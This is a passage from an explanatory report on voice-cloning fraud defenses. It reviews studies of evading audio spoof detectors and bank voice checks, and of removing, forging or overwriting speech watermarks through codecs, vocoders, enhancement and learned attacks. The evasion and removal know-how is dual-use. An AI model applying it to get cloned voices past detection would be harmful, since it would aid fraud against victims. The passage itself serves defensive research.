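The first row is among the most dramatic results, and the second shows that the method sometimes doesn't help. The last two rows seem more relevant to current products, because these detectors are newer and almost always caught ordinary clips from the same system. An evasion rate of 18% or 27% is still enough for an attacker who needs only one clip to get through.

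Clips that FoeGlass made to evade one of the eight main detectors also evaded the others more often than ordinary clips did, in almost every pairing of detectors. But the scripts it found were mostly small talk about dinner plans, weekends and lost work. A fraudster has to use a particular victim's voice and deliver a particular message. Neither requirement applied to FoeGlass. It also hasn't been tested against a commercial detector, although some of its developers work at Reality Defender, which sells one.

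### Generators trained to evade detectors

A fraudster who retrains the generator gets speech that needs no further processing. Cui, Salvi and colleagues retrained the vocoder of a text-to-speech system in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (November 2026), penalising it whenever a detector recognised its output as synthetic. They had white-box access to two detectors, RawNet2 and TSSD, and held out a third, AASIST, to test whether the effect would carry over. The table shows the EERs.

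| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.85% |
| Trained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

After the vocoders were retrained against both, RawNet2 caught only 7% of their fakes at its normal threshold. Twenty expert listeners also found the retrained vocoders more realistic than the original. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors and listeners may respond to some of the same flaws.

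The carry-over to AASIST is impressive, but the setting favoured it. All three detectors are older academic designs trained to recognise fakes from the same source, the original version of this system. A deployed detector trained on dozens of generators might rely on other cues. The experiment did not include a phone line or a commercial product.

Training a speech generator can help an attacker a little even when no detector is used in the training. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) tuned the acoustic model of F5-TTS, an open system, to make its output more like reconstructed genuine speech. The EER of a detector built on XLS-R rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, and that of a small version of AASIST rose from 28.8% to 47.7%. Nearly two thirds of the AASIST increase came from a change in loudness alone, so it reflects AASIST's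 sensitivity to loudness more than the quality of the fakes.

### Attack, retrain, retest

Developers can run all these attacks on their own detector, add the clips that fool it to the training data with the correct labels, retrain it, and attack again. Resemble AI does this with Proteus, repeating the search after each retraining to recheck old weaknesses and look for new ones. It hasn't published the detector's results from before and after this process, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps.

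*DeePen* reports how much retraining helped an academic detector. The detector's average accuracy across unprocessed clips and 17 kinds of change rose from 82.0% to 94.9% after training on all 17. Before retraining, its accuracy on unprocessed clips alone was 99.4%. Training on only nine of the changes did almost as well, so some of the protection extended to changes the detector hadn't seen in training. However, the experiments tested the changes one at a time, and an attacker can combine them.

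Shin and colleagues found that defenders can also adapt to a retrained generator by retraining the detector. Further training on about 2,600 of the generator's clips and as many genuine ones cut the XLS-R detector's EER on the tuned speech from 19.4% to 1.7%. When the training clips came from a different speech collection, the EER fell to 7.5%. The tuned speech therefore still contained evidence of synthesis that the detector had not yet learned to use. But training on the first set also raised the detector's EER on an older phone-speech benchmark from 2.9% to 8.4%, so developers would have to keep mixing in old material to avoid losing accuracy there. They would also need samples of the new speech, and a fraudster who keeps a tuned generator private and uses it only on live calls gives them few recordings to train on.

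Retraining on FoeGlass clips also improved detectors. One called RawNetLite missed 49.6% of ordinary clips from one speech system before this retraining and 8.2% afterwards, while retraining on ordinary clips reduced the figure only to 29.6%. AASIST, which FoeGlass had never attacked, improved from 15.2% to 0.2% with the same FoeGlass clips. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured these improvements on ordinary clips and don't report a second FoeGlass attack on the retrained detectors, so the results don't show whether the improvements would hold against a new attack.

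Alavi recomputed the attack against each retrained detector, and the gains were much smaller. Training against a changing set of worst-case filters reduced the EER under attack on In-the-Wild from 37.2% to 27.8%, but raised the EER on unattacked speech from 11.0% to 13.1%. In a check on two training runs, letting the attack run three times as long raised the retrained detector's EER from 32.3% to 36.1%. Training against added noise, a common defence, resulted in an EER of 44.9% against filters, which was worse than with no defence.

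Alavi's most practical result may be about which saved version of a detector to keep. Developers usually save several during training and keep the one that does best on familiar fakes. Choosing the one that did best on unfamiliar synthesis systems reduced the standard detector's EER under attack from 47.4% to 18.3% on a validation set, about the same result as training against worst-case filters. This requires no new defence, but the comparison covers only three training runs and one collection.

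Retraining clearly fixes known weaknesses, often very well. There is little evidence that these fixes last, because most of these experiments end once the defender has retrained the detector. Alavi's experiment is the main exception, and in it the attacker kept much of the advantage.

### Hidden scores, query limits and extra detectors

Attackers who see a detector's score, and not just its verdict, can tell whether a failed clip came close. Proteus, FoeGlass and the rewording attack all relied on scores. *MixedTruth* (2026) shows how much harder the search can be without them. In 2,000 attacks on a detector called TruMix, the attacker saw only the predicted label. After 100 queries, nearly every clip had the label the attacker wanted, but only 0.13% met all the test's conditions, which included keeping the words and the speaker's identity. After 5,000 queries, 9.75% did. That average includes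 clips with genuine speech and a synthetic background, which were the easiest to attack. TruMix was most resistant when the attacker had to make synthetic speech pass as real.

Hiding scores therefore seems worthwhile, although *MixedTruth* doesn't directly compare the same attack with and without them. Hiding scores also makes query limits more effective. At three attempts a day, 5,000 queries would take more than four and a half years, whereas a customer with an API key and no limit might make them in an afternoon.

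As with consent checks, a fraudster can get around a query limit by using several accounts. A detector's operator could instead look for long series of nearly identical files, which many attacks submit. The system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) recognised such series after 20 to 45 queries on average. It worked on images, so its performance on audio is unknown. It would probably be less effective against an attack like FoeGlass, which submits a newly written sentence each time.

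Neither measure stops attackers who develop their attack on other detectors. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) describes an attack on detectors of synthetic singing that never queries its target, because platforms may hide scores and limit queries. The attacker computes the distortion on their own detectors and hopes it also fools the target. This may not work when the target detector is secret, but a fraudster who has downloaded a dozen open detectors can discard every clip that fails to fool most of them before making a call.

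Using several detectors together should lower the attacker's odds. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of fakes, and the operator raises an alarm if either one flags a call. If their errors are independent, a fake gets past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so an attacker choosing clips at random would need 400 attempts on average instead of 20. Combining detectors also produces more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.5% each, the pair would flag about 1% of genuine calls.

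That calculation relies heavily on the detectors failing independently, and the results from Cui and colleagues suggest that they often don't. A vocoder trained against RawNet2 alone reduced TSSD's accuracy almost as much as RawNet2's. AASIST kept more of its accuracy, so a different design does help, but far less than the multiplication implies. Operators would do better to combine detectors that differ in training data as well as design, and to keep at least one that fraudsters can't buy or download to practise on.

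### Voice authentication at banks

Some banks use a caller's voice as a form of identification. A clone then has to pass two tests at once, because speaker verification must find that it matches the customer's stored voiceprint and the spoof detector must find that a human is speaking. In symbols, the attack succeeds only if

*S*ᵥ > *τ*ᵥ and *S*ₛ > *τ*ₛ,

where *S*ᵥ is the voice-match score, *S*ₛ is the spoof detector's score for genuineness, and each *τ* is the threshold that the bank has chosen. The two requirements can conflict. A distortion that hides the traces of synthesis may also make the voice less like the customer's.

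As in a consent check, the voice match alone offers little protection, so security depends almost entirely on the spoof detector. Kamel and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which up to 82.7% of clones passed speaker verification set for high security. They also cite an attack that fooled commercial speaker verification services, such as Microsoft Azure's, in up to 89.3% of cases without querying them first.

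Attackers can also target speaker verification and spoof detection together. In one black-box attack by some of the same researchers, 82% of the altered clones passed both. However, the attack hides its changes in parts of the sound that people can't hear, and according to the survey, phone lines and lossy compression may remove those parts. A 2023 attack worked when played aloud, but it was less effective against detectors built on pre-trained speech models, and it required a modified phone, which high-security apps often block.

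A clone may even pass the spoof test by accident. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) describes an impersonation attack guided by speaker verification scores. Its output was considerably harder for a spoof detector to recognise than speech from a standard cloning system, apparently because the detector's training data included no speech from the modified vocoder. That data dated from 2019, so a bank whose detector was trained on current data might do better.

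Banks can lock an account after a few failures, which the operator of a public detection website cannot do. How much this helps depends on the detector. In the earlier consent-check example, three attempts gave a clone only a 12% chance against a detector that misses 5% of clones. If the attacker has found a method that passes both tests 82% of the time, three calls are enough in more than 99% of cases. A lockout therefore helps when the detector is good, but does almost nothing when the attacker has already learned to beat it elsewhere. It can also lock out genuine customers whose echoing kitchens or poor connections produce the kind of false positive that Proteus found. The voice check is the weakest part of this arrangement, and a bank relies on it alone if it lets a voice approve a payment without a PIN, a known device or a call back.

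### Commercial detectors under attack

The direct evidence on deployed detectors is limited to three unnamed products in *DeePen*, two in the rewording study by Nguyen and colleagues, and Resemble AI's tests of its own detector. Some of the unnamed products may be the same. Each product made serious errors under at least one attack or, in the case of the second product in the rewording study, already mislabelled a lot of genuine speech, but none failed under every attack. Both studies of unnamed products date from the first half of 2025, and commercial detectors have since improved greatly on fixed tests. Part of that improvement probably carries over to adaptive attacks, since ASVspoof 5 includes fakes with filters computed against other detectors. But a published attack on another detector is still easier to handle than a new attack designed for the detector in use.

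In published experiments of this kind, the most worrying methods, FoeGlass and the retrained vocoder of Cui and colleagues, have been tested only against academic detectors. None of the attacks on commercial detectors combined a phone line, a cloned relative's voice and listeners who judged whether the result was still convincing. These studies also don't report round-by-round results for a commercial detector that is repeatedly attacked and retrained. A vendor could commission such a test fairly cheaply by giving outside researchers a fixed number of queries and publishing the results, including how often the detector rejected genuine speech.

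Until then, a good commercial detector will probably stop many fraudsters who use a standard cloning tool and get no feedback. If Del Mastro's phone had warned her, the people who called her would have learned only that the call had failed. But if the vendor had also sold the detector through an open API that returned scores, the callers could have practiced against it first. Vendors can make this harder by giving phone companies and banks a different version from the one they offer to the public.

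## Watermarks in synthetic speech and their removal

A spoof detector looks for traces that a speech generator leaves by accident, and these get fainter as generators improve. A watermark is a signal that the provider adds on purpose, so it doesn't depend on flaws in the synthetic voice. If Del Mastro's callers used a provider that watermarks its speech, her phone could in principle have recognised the watermark during the few seconds she heard what sounded like her daughter. But this would have worked only if the watermark survived the phone line, and perhaps a loudspeaker, and the callers hadn't removed it.

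### How an embedder and a detector learn together

Most recent schemes use two neural networks. The embedder takes finished speech, *x*, and computes a faint signal, *δ*, and the provider releases *x* + *δ*. The detector takes any recording and outputs a flag (marked or unmarked), a string of bits, or both. The bits form a message, which might identify a version of the model or a customer's account.

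*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of AudioSeal, a watermarking scheme developed at Meta. In each training step, the embedder marks a batch of one-second clips. Software replaces some stretches with unmarked speech or silence, then damages the clips with edits such as filtering, echo, noise or compression. The detector estimates the probability that each of a clip's 16,000 samples carries the mark. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and the audible difference between the original and marked speech. Over 600,000 steps, the embedder learns to put the signal where it survives the edits and where louder speech at similar frequencies makes it hard to hear, an effect called auditory masking. Listeners rated the quality of the marked speech at 77 out of 100 on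 average, compared with 80 for untouched recordings.

A louder watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear. Watermarking networks learn to withstand only the kinds of audio damage included in their training, and a sufficiently different kind can remove the mark.

### Where five schemes put the mark

AudioSeal puts most of its signal at the lower frequencies, where speech carries the most energy. *WavMark* (2023) describes a scheme that turns speech into a spectrogram and hides the message with an invertible network, which is run in reverse to recover the message. According to San Roman and colleagues, WavMark mainly uses high frequencies and hides 32 bits in each second. Ten of those bits form a fixed pattern that marks where a message begins. Searching for this pattern is slow. On unmarked clips of one to ten seconds, WavMark's detector took 1.7 seconds on average, while AudioSeal's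 took three milliseconds. The difference matters to a phone company because nearly all of its calls are unmarked.

*SilentCipher* (Singh, Takahashi et al., 2024) confines its watermark to the lower half of the spectrum and keeps it weaker than the original sound at every frequency. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) reports that PerTh, which Resemble AI includes by default in its Chatterbox speech system, also depends on masking.

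*VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the watermark in the characteristics of the speaker's voice. A neural codec separates what a person says from how their voice sounds, and the system changes the numbers describing the voice before rebuilding the audio. A cloning system has to copy those voice characteristics from its sample, so a clone made from a marked recording can inherit the mark.

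| Scheme | Where the mark sits | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | The waveform, mostly where speech is loudest | A flag and, optionally, 16 bits |
| WavMark | The spectrogram, mostly at high frequencies | 32 bits a second, 10 of them fixed |
| SilentCipher | The lower half of the spectrum, under louder sound | 32 or 40 bits, repeated |
| PerTh | Frequency bands that louder speech masks | A message that its detector reports as a flag |
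| VoiceMark | The codec's description of the speaker's voice | 16 bits |

### How often bits match by chance

Suppose a provider uses a 16-bit message and counts a recording as marked if at least 15 bits match. In unmarked audio, each bit should match with a probability of one half, so all 65,536 possible strings are equally likely. One of them matches completely and 16 differ in a single bit. The chance of a false match is therefore 17 in 65,536, or about 0.03%. For a message of *k* bits of which at least *τ* must match, the general formula is

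false positive rate = Σ C(*k*, *i*) / 2ᵏ, summed from *i* = *τ* to *k*,

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *k*.

In the earlier example of a million calls, 100 of them with clones, the 15-of-16 rule would raise about 260 false alarms, compared with about 5,000 for a spoof detector with a 0.5% error rate. If every clone carried a readable mark, 28% of the rule's alarms would be correct. Requiring all 16 bits to match would cut the false alarms to about 15 and raise that share to 87%, but one damaged bit would then hide a clone.

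Damage to the message quickly reduces the number of clips that pass. The table assumes that bits fail independently.

| Bits recovered correctly | Marked clips that pass the 15-of-16 rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.03% |

When half of the watermark's bits are corrupted, marked audio is detected no more often than unmarked audio, so the message can't be recovered. An attacker doesn't need to corrupt that many, because corrupting a fifth of the bits lets 86% of marked clips escape detection.

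Real detectors don't always read zeros and ones equally often in unmarked speech. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's detector on 10,000 genuine clips and found that its bit scores centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, so it leaned towards zeros. If each bit came out as zero 60% of the time, a 16-bit message of all zeros would match by chance in 0.33% of clips, about 13 times as often as the formula predicts. Providers therefore have to measure false positives on real speech.

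Giving each customer a different message can also increase the risk of false matches. If a provider has 1,000 valid 16-bit messages and accepts a match with any of them, the chance of a false match could be as high as 26%. AudioSeal avoids this by using the flag to detect whether a clip is marked before reading the message. But 16 bits are still too few to identify customers reliably. When San Roman and colleagues edited the clips and simulated 10,000 possible sources, AudioSeal identified the correct source for only 56% of the clips.

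Many of the robustness tests use a much looser threshold, which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked clips. A phone company couldn't use that threshold because it would raise 10,000 false alarms per million unmarked calls. The detection rates in those tests would be lower at a stricter threshold.

### Compression, phone lines and loudspeakers

Ordinary compression does little harm to the better schemes. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, detected AudioSeal in 100% of clips after compression with MP3, Vorbis and Opus, which is common in internet calls. The detection threshold wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked clips. WavMark was also detected in 100% of clips after MP3 and Opus, but in 83% after Vorbis at its lower quality setting. *StreamMark* (2026) reports that a newer scheme recovered more than 99.89% of its message after Opus, and 87% after MP3 at a very low bit rate.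 At 87%, a detector using a 16-bit message and the 15-of-16 rule would miss more than half of the clips.

Watermarks held up less well against Opus compression in an older test. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *AudioMarkBench* that Opus could remove AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre watermarks while the speech still sounded good. They kept each detector's threshold fixed, whereas Juvela chose thresholds after compressing both marked and unmarked clips in the same way, which probably explains part of the difference. A phone company can do what Juvela did only if it knows how a call has been compressed.

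None of these studies used a real phone line. The closest test, by Juvela, used clips with no sound above 4 kHz, which is roughly the upper limit of a traditional call. AudioSeal and WavMark both scored 100% on these clips. Simulated room echo reduced AudioSeal's score to 82% and left WavMark's at 100%.

Playback through loudspeakers is a bigger problem. For *SoK* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues played marked clips through a laptop's speaker and recorded them half a metre away. Of the nine schemes they tested, only WavMark and Timbre kept most of their message. The others, including AudioSeal and SilentCipher, returned nearly random bits, and at five metres every scheme failed. The test used only five clips per scheme, and a scammer would probably hold the phone closer than half a metre. Still, anyone who plays a clone into a phone may damage the watermark without meaning to.

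Neural codecs can be either ordinary processing or a means of attack. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that they are becoming common in speech generation, distribution and editing. In Juvela's tests, AudioSeal's watermark remained fully detectable after one such codec. A second codec, EnCodec, reduced the detection rate to 99% at one bit rate and 63% at half that bit rate. After each of four newer codecs, detection fell to between 1% and 2%, about the rate expected by chance. If calling apps adopt codecs like these four, they will erase AudioSeal's watermark from every call, even when nobody is trying to remove it.

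Cleaning up a noisy recording can also remove a watermark. Zhong and colleagues found that four speech-enhancement programs left the marks of six schemes largely intact, with average detection rates of 93% or more. Two newer programs, which use language models to regenerate the speech, removed nearly all the marks without any further processing. A podcaster removing background hum could therefore strip a watermark by accident.

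### Removal by attackers who know the scheme

An attacker's access to the detector used to matter a great deal for deliberate watermark removal. San Roman and colleagues gave one simulated attacker AudioSeal's detector and had others work with substitutes they trained themselves. The attacker with this white-box access raised the detection error by around 80% while the speech still sounded good. The others had to degrade the audio badly to raise the error by 50%. San Roman and colleagues concluded that a provider can publish its training code but should keep the detector secret. Anyone can download the released version of AudioSeal, so a provider would have to train its own to keep the detector secret.

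*AudioMarkBench*, the first systematic comparison of audio watermarks, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Liu and colleagues attacked three schemes with 15 kinds of changes to the audio. With white-box access, they removed every watermark while keeping acceptable sound quality. With black-box access and 10,000 rounds of queries, they removed WavMark's watermark and the messages of Timbre and AudioSeal while keeping good quality, but they could remove AudioSeal's flag only by badly degrading the audio. With few queries, all three schemes resisted removal well. Under several of the attacks, watermarks were easier to remove from women's voices than from men's, so a provider that tests mostly on men's voices would overestimate its protection.

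A provider could protect its watermark against these attacks as it would a spoof detector, by hiding scores and limiting queries. It could even let the public check recordings, as Senator Hassan asked, if the checking page gave only yes or no answers. These defenses don't stop more recent attacks, which don't use the detector at all.

### Removal without the detector

Wen and colleagues surveyed 22 watermarking schemes, reproduced the nine that had public code, and attacked those nine with 22 types of change in 109 configurations. The attacker had no access to the embedder or detector. No scheme withstood every attack, and one simple edit left fewer than 60% of the watermark bits correct in all nine while the audio kept a high quality score. The Timbre scheme did best, resisting every other digital edit tested.

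Wen and colleagues also passed marked speech through voice conversion, which reduced all the schemes they tested this way to about 50% of bits correct. They describe the loss of quality as acceptable, but their standard was low. PESQ, a software score that compares speech with the original and reaches about 4.5, fell from 4.17 to between 1.07 and 2.33. PESQ underrates rebuilt speech that sounds fine but doesn't line up with the original, so the loss of quality is probably greater than they suggest but smaller than the scores imply.

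Some attackers can collect pairs of recordings of the same speech, one with the watermark and one without. Kumara (2026), in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, used a small number of these pairs to work out where each of ten schemes puts its signal, then chose an attack suited to that location. This removed WavMark's and SilentCipher's messages and AudioSeal's flag while keeping PESQ speech-quality scores at 3.6 or higher, which Kumara counts as nearly transparent. Attacks on VoiceMark, AlignMark, WMCodec and AWARE, which hide the watermark in learned representations of the speech, succeeded only when they spoiled the audio.

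After the attacks, 5.9% of WavMark's message bits and 10.3% of SilentCipher's were scored as correct, whereas random guessing would give 50%. The scores are probably this low because clips with no readable message counted as 0%. The detector still recognised the mark in about 6% of WavMark's clips, close to the 5.9% of bits scored as correct. If the attack had instead flipped 94% of WavMark's bits, the provider could have recovered most of the message by flipping every bit.

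Anyone who can download a scheme's embedder can make pairs of marked and unmarked speech. Pairs should be harder to get from a cloning service that returns only marked speech, but this gives the provider limited protection because an attack learned on one scheme can work on another. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HarmonicAttack*, trained a removal network on speech marked with AudioSeal, and it also worked against schemes that were not used in its training. Against AudioMarkNet, the hardest scheme in their tests, it succeeded 92% of the time on one speech collection, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. They attribute this transfer to masking, since every designer has to hide the signal under loud speech and the marks therefore tend to end up in similar places.

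The attack in *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also worked without paired recordings, using only marked recordings and public collections of ordinary speech. Across AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and AudioMarkNet, it succeeded 92% of the time on one collection and 96% on another, and speech recognition software could still recognize most of the speech. AudioSeal was the most resistant, but its mark still failed about 85% of the time.

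The attacks by Zhong and colleagues required only the watermarked file. They tried a neural codec, a vocoder and several kinds of speech enhancement on six watermarking schemes, and counted a mark as removed if the detector found it in no more than 10% of clips. The table combines their results with Kumara's and, for VoiceMark, with a codec test by its developers. Percentages are detection rates.

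| Scheme | Neural codec | Vocoder | Strongest speech enhancement | Attack learned from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | Survived, 100% | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| WavMark | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| SilentCipher | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Timbre | Removed | Survived, 100% | Removed | Message damaged, flag survived |
| PerTh | Partly survived, 60% | Survived, 100% | Removed | Not tested |
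| AlignMark | Survived, 98% | Survived, 91% | Removed | Survived |
| VoiceMark | Survived | Not tested | Not tested | Survived |

The strongest enhancement left no more than 1.5% of the watermarks detectable in five schemes and 6.5% in AlignMark. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the resulting speech an average of 4.05 out of 5. However, Zhong and colleagues note that this kind of enhancement alters the sound of the voice to some extent, and they didn't measure by how much. A fraudster needs the voice to remain recognisable, so an attack that succeeded in their test may not always fool a relative on a call.

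Watermarks are also easier to remove for phone fraud, because the audio doesn't have to sound good. Kumara treats VoiceMark as resistant because attacking it reduced PESQ to 1.52, which is too low for uses such as audiobooks. But the attack left only 62% of the message bits correct, and the detector recognised the mark in just over half of the clips. A scam call may need only a few seconds of crying, and the victim might blame the distortion on a bad line. Schemes rated as resistant may therefore protect against fraud less well than the published results suggest.

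### Why rebuilt speech loses the mark

Most edits add something to the original waveform or remove something from it. In re-synthesis, a neural codec or vocoder reduces the speech to a compact description, discards the waveform, and generates new audio from the description.

A codec's description of speech can be extremely short. Uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes 384,000 bits a second. One of the codecs in Juvela's tests uses 1,100, or about one bit for every 350. A 16-bit watermark message would easily fit, but the codec's developers trained it to use those bits for what listeners notice, which is the words, the melody of the sentence and the character of the voice. Watermarks are designed to go unnoticed, and the less noticeable a watermark is, the less the codec's training favors preserving it.

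This also explains why re-synthesis can work even when a scheme has no flaw and the attacker doesn't know which scheme was used. Whether a mark survives depends on what the description includes. Timbre changes the strength of the sound at each frequency, which is roughly the information a vocoder works from, and Timbre's training simulated a similar reconstruction. Its mark survived the vocoder in every clip but did not survive the codec. AudioSeal, which was trained on edits that included EnCodec's kind of compression, survived the codec but not the vocoder.

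Regenerating speech with a language model changes the audio more than milder enhancement does. The software predicts a sequence of codes for clean speech and builds the audio from those, so even the fine structure of the vowels is new. AlignMark's watermark survived milder enhancement because it follows the structure of the speech, so software that recreates the speech tends to recreate the watermark too. This protection fails when the new speech has a noticeably different structure, but the speech then also begins to sound less like the victim.

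### Marks that survive rebuilding, and their cost

Developers can include neural codecs among the edits used in training, but the choice of codec matters a lot. Juvela trained otherwise identical schemes on different codecs. Training on EnCodec gave a detection rate of 99.7% after EnCodec but below 7% after each of the five other codecs, and it reduced the rate on speech that had gone through no codec to 21%. Training on two newer codecs with very low bit rates worked much better, giving detection rates between 63% and 98% on all six codecs, including the four not used in training.

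| Processing | AudioSeal | Juvela's scheme trained on two codecs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% | 87% |
| Simulated room echo | 82% | 25% |
| Least favourable single codec | 1% | 63% |
| Three codecs in a row | 2% | 22% |

AudioSeal holds up better against ordinary processing, and Juvela's scheme holds up better against codecs. A provider that chose Juvela's scheme would gain some resistance to attackers but miss some audio from people who aren't trying to hide anything. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since AudioSeal was trained on echo and many other edits, while Juvela's scheme was trained only on codecs. Combining the two kinds of training might avoid the trade-off. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) combines broad training with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that the detector can repair a damaged message. It reports the best resistance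 so far to codecs, denoisers and vocoders, with sound quality comparable to existing schemes.

Other developers put the mark in the codec's own representation of speech, on the theory that codecs preserve similar features. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that one such scheme, DeltaMark, remained detectable in 89% of clips after four passes through EnCodec, compared with 11% for AudioSeal and none for WavMark. A version trained without codecs still reached 87%, so the mark's location seems to matter more here than the training. The recovery rate for the message in the mark was only 25%, so a provider could tell that its system made a clip but usually not which customer ordered it. *NeuMark* (2026) also reports that aligning the mark with a codec's representation substantially improves its survival.

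VoiceMark ties the message to the speaker's voice, which an attacker has to preserve to make a convincing clone. Li and colleagues gave marked recordings to three cloning systems as voice samples and recovered 96% to 98% of the message bits from the clones. With AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, they recovered about 50%, which is no better than guessing. At 96% accuracy, about 87% of clips would meet the requirement that at least 15 of 16 bits match, if the errors were independent.

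VoiceMark reduces sound quality more than AudioSeal does, with a PESQ score of 2.20 compared with 4.32. Fifteen listeners also rated its similarity to the original lower, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 4.67. But most of the loss in PESQ comes from the codec, which scored only 2.58 without any mark. If a provider's cloning system already ends in a codec, its audio already has that loss, so adding the mark might reduce quality much less than these figures suggest.

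These newer schemes have mostly faced attacks that their developers chose. Zhong and colleagues' strongest enhancement, which defeated AlignMark, is the obvious next test for VoiceMark and DeltaMark. Wen and colleagues add that nobody can repair a mark in audio already in circulation. This is a serious weakness for a music label whose songs stay online for decades. It matters less for phone fraud, since a provider that learns of a new attack can start marking new clones differently the next day.

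### People who leave the mark in place

A watermark can be useful even if a determined attacker can remove it, because many people won't try. They may not know about it or may not expect anyone to check. In those cases the watermark only has to survive ordinary processing, and AudioSeal's detection rate was 100% after MP3 and Opus compression.

ElevenLabs' own tool failed to recognise the Biden robocall from the phone recording. A watermark that remained detectable after phone transmission could have identified ElevenLabs as the source as soon as a reporter had a recording, and one with a message long enough to identify the account could have led to the magician who made it. A watermark wouldn't have stopped the calls, which went out before anyone checked.

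Watermarks are less of an obstacle to professional fraudsters, who need to learn about removal only once and can then use the same software on every clip. They can also use a provider that doesn't mark its speech, or downloaded software that lets them switch the mark off. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a voice is real, although finding one is strong evidence that the voice is synthetic, unless someone forged the mark. A phone that displayed "no watermark found" during a call like Del Mastro's would do harm if the recipient took it as reassurance.

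Someone also has to look for the mark, and each scheme needs its own detector, so a phone company that wanted to cover ten providers might have to run ten detectors. If each used the 15-of-16 rule, together they would raise about 2,600 false alarms in a million calls, roughly half as many as a spoof detector with a 0.5% error rate. Longer messages would almost eliminate these false alarms. If at least 30 of 32 bits had to match, each scheme should produce a false match about once in eight million clips. But the mark would then have to carry twice as many bits through the phone line, in a clip that may last only a few seconds.

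## Forged watermarks, signed metadata and false accusations

A watermark is strong evidence that a voice is synthetic only if nobody except the provider can add it. The detector can't distinguish speech generated by the provider's system from a genuine recording that someone marked later. If a forger could mark a real voicemail from Del Mastro's daughter, the software that should have exposed the scam call would label the voicemail synthetic.

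### Marks on genuine speech

The simplest way to forge a mark is to run the scheme's own embedder on a genuine recording, which anyone can do if the embedder is free to download. A provider can train a private version, but attackers have other methods. Liu and colleagues define forgery as the reverse of removal, with the attacker adding a faint distortion to unmarked speech so that the detector reports a mark. An attacker may also be able to copy a mark from one recording to another, because in most schemes the mark depends little on the speech that carries it. *KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that such copying worked on one leading scheme, though not on every scheme that lacks a secret key.

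A provider can sometimes recognise a crude forgery from the scores its detector computes for each bit of the message before rounding it to 0 or 1. In properly marked speech, these scores form two clusters well away from the cut-off, while an earlier forgery method left most of them close to it. In *Learning to Evade*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a check that flags a recording if any bit's score is outside the normal range. They then designed an attack that moves the scores back into that range, and the check caught fewer than 10% of the forged or replaced marks. The attacker needed the bit scores and a few clips with real marks, so a public tool that returns only yes or no would make the attack harder.

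A tighter check would soon flag honest users' clips as forgeries. If each of 16 bits in a properly marked clip had an independent 1% chance of falling outside the range, the check would flag about 15% of those clips.

### Replacing one mark with another

An attacker can also write a new watermark over an existing one. If the watermark's message identifies a customer's account, the new one could point to someone else's. *Yours or Mine?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on three schemes, with attackers who had different levels of access. The table shows how often the original message could no longer be read correctly.

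| What the attacker has | AudioSeal | Timbre | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme's own embedder | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Knowledge of the design, and a copy they trained themselves | 100% | 98.4–99.9% | 99.5–100% |

The attacker's message was readable in at least 97% of clips in every test. Attackers who didn't know which scheme they faced also succeeded nearly every time, either by querying the detector fewer than ten times or by applying all three schemes in turn. That second result is limited because the right scheme was always among the three.

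Yao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed even one bit of the original message, which is a lenient standard. But for AudioSeal about half the bits were wrong, as many as random guessing would produce, so the original message was lost. Timbre kept slightly more of the message, with about 40% of bits wrong in one set of tests.

When the attacker added a second watermark with a different scheme's embedder, the original watermark remained readable. A recording can therefore carry watermarks from two providers, and the watermarks alone don't show which was added first or whether either provider generated the speech.

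### Adding a secret key

Zhu and colleagues' own scheme, KeyBound, is designed to prevent both kinds of forgery. It scrambles a 16-bit message with a secret key and shapes the mark to fit the speech it goes into. Anyone can detect that a clip carries a mark, but only someone with the key can read whose mark it is. The verifier attributes a clip to a provider only if it detects a mark and at least 14 of the 16 bits match the provider's registered message. A random message passes about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% under the 15-of-16 rule. In the experiments, the verifier rejected marks transplanted from other recordings.

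The 0.2% applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the key and has only one recording. KeyBound uses the same scrambling pattern every time, and Zhu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who know the message in a marked clip. That's a serious gap for a provider that puts account numbers in its marks, because a customer who knows their own number might be able to work out the pattern.

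*Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark that carries a digital signature, which the signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. According to the paper, a valid result shows that the message is intact, not that the audio is authentic. An optional mode also ties the signature to features of the speech, and it rejected every transplanted watermark in the tests.

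### What a C2PA signature covers

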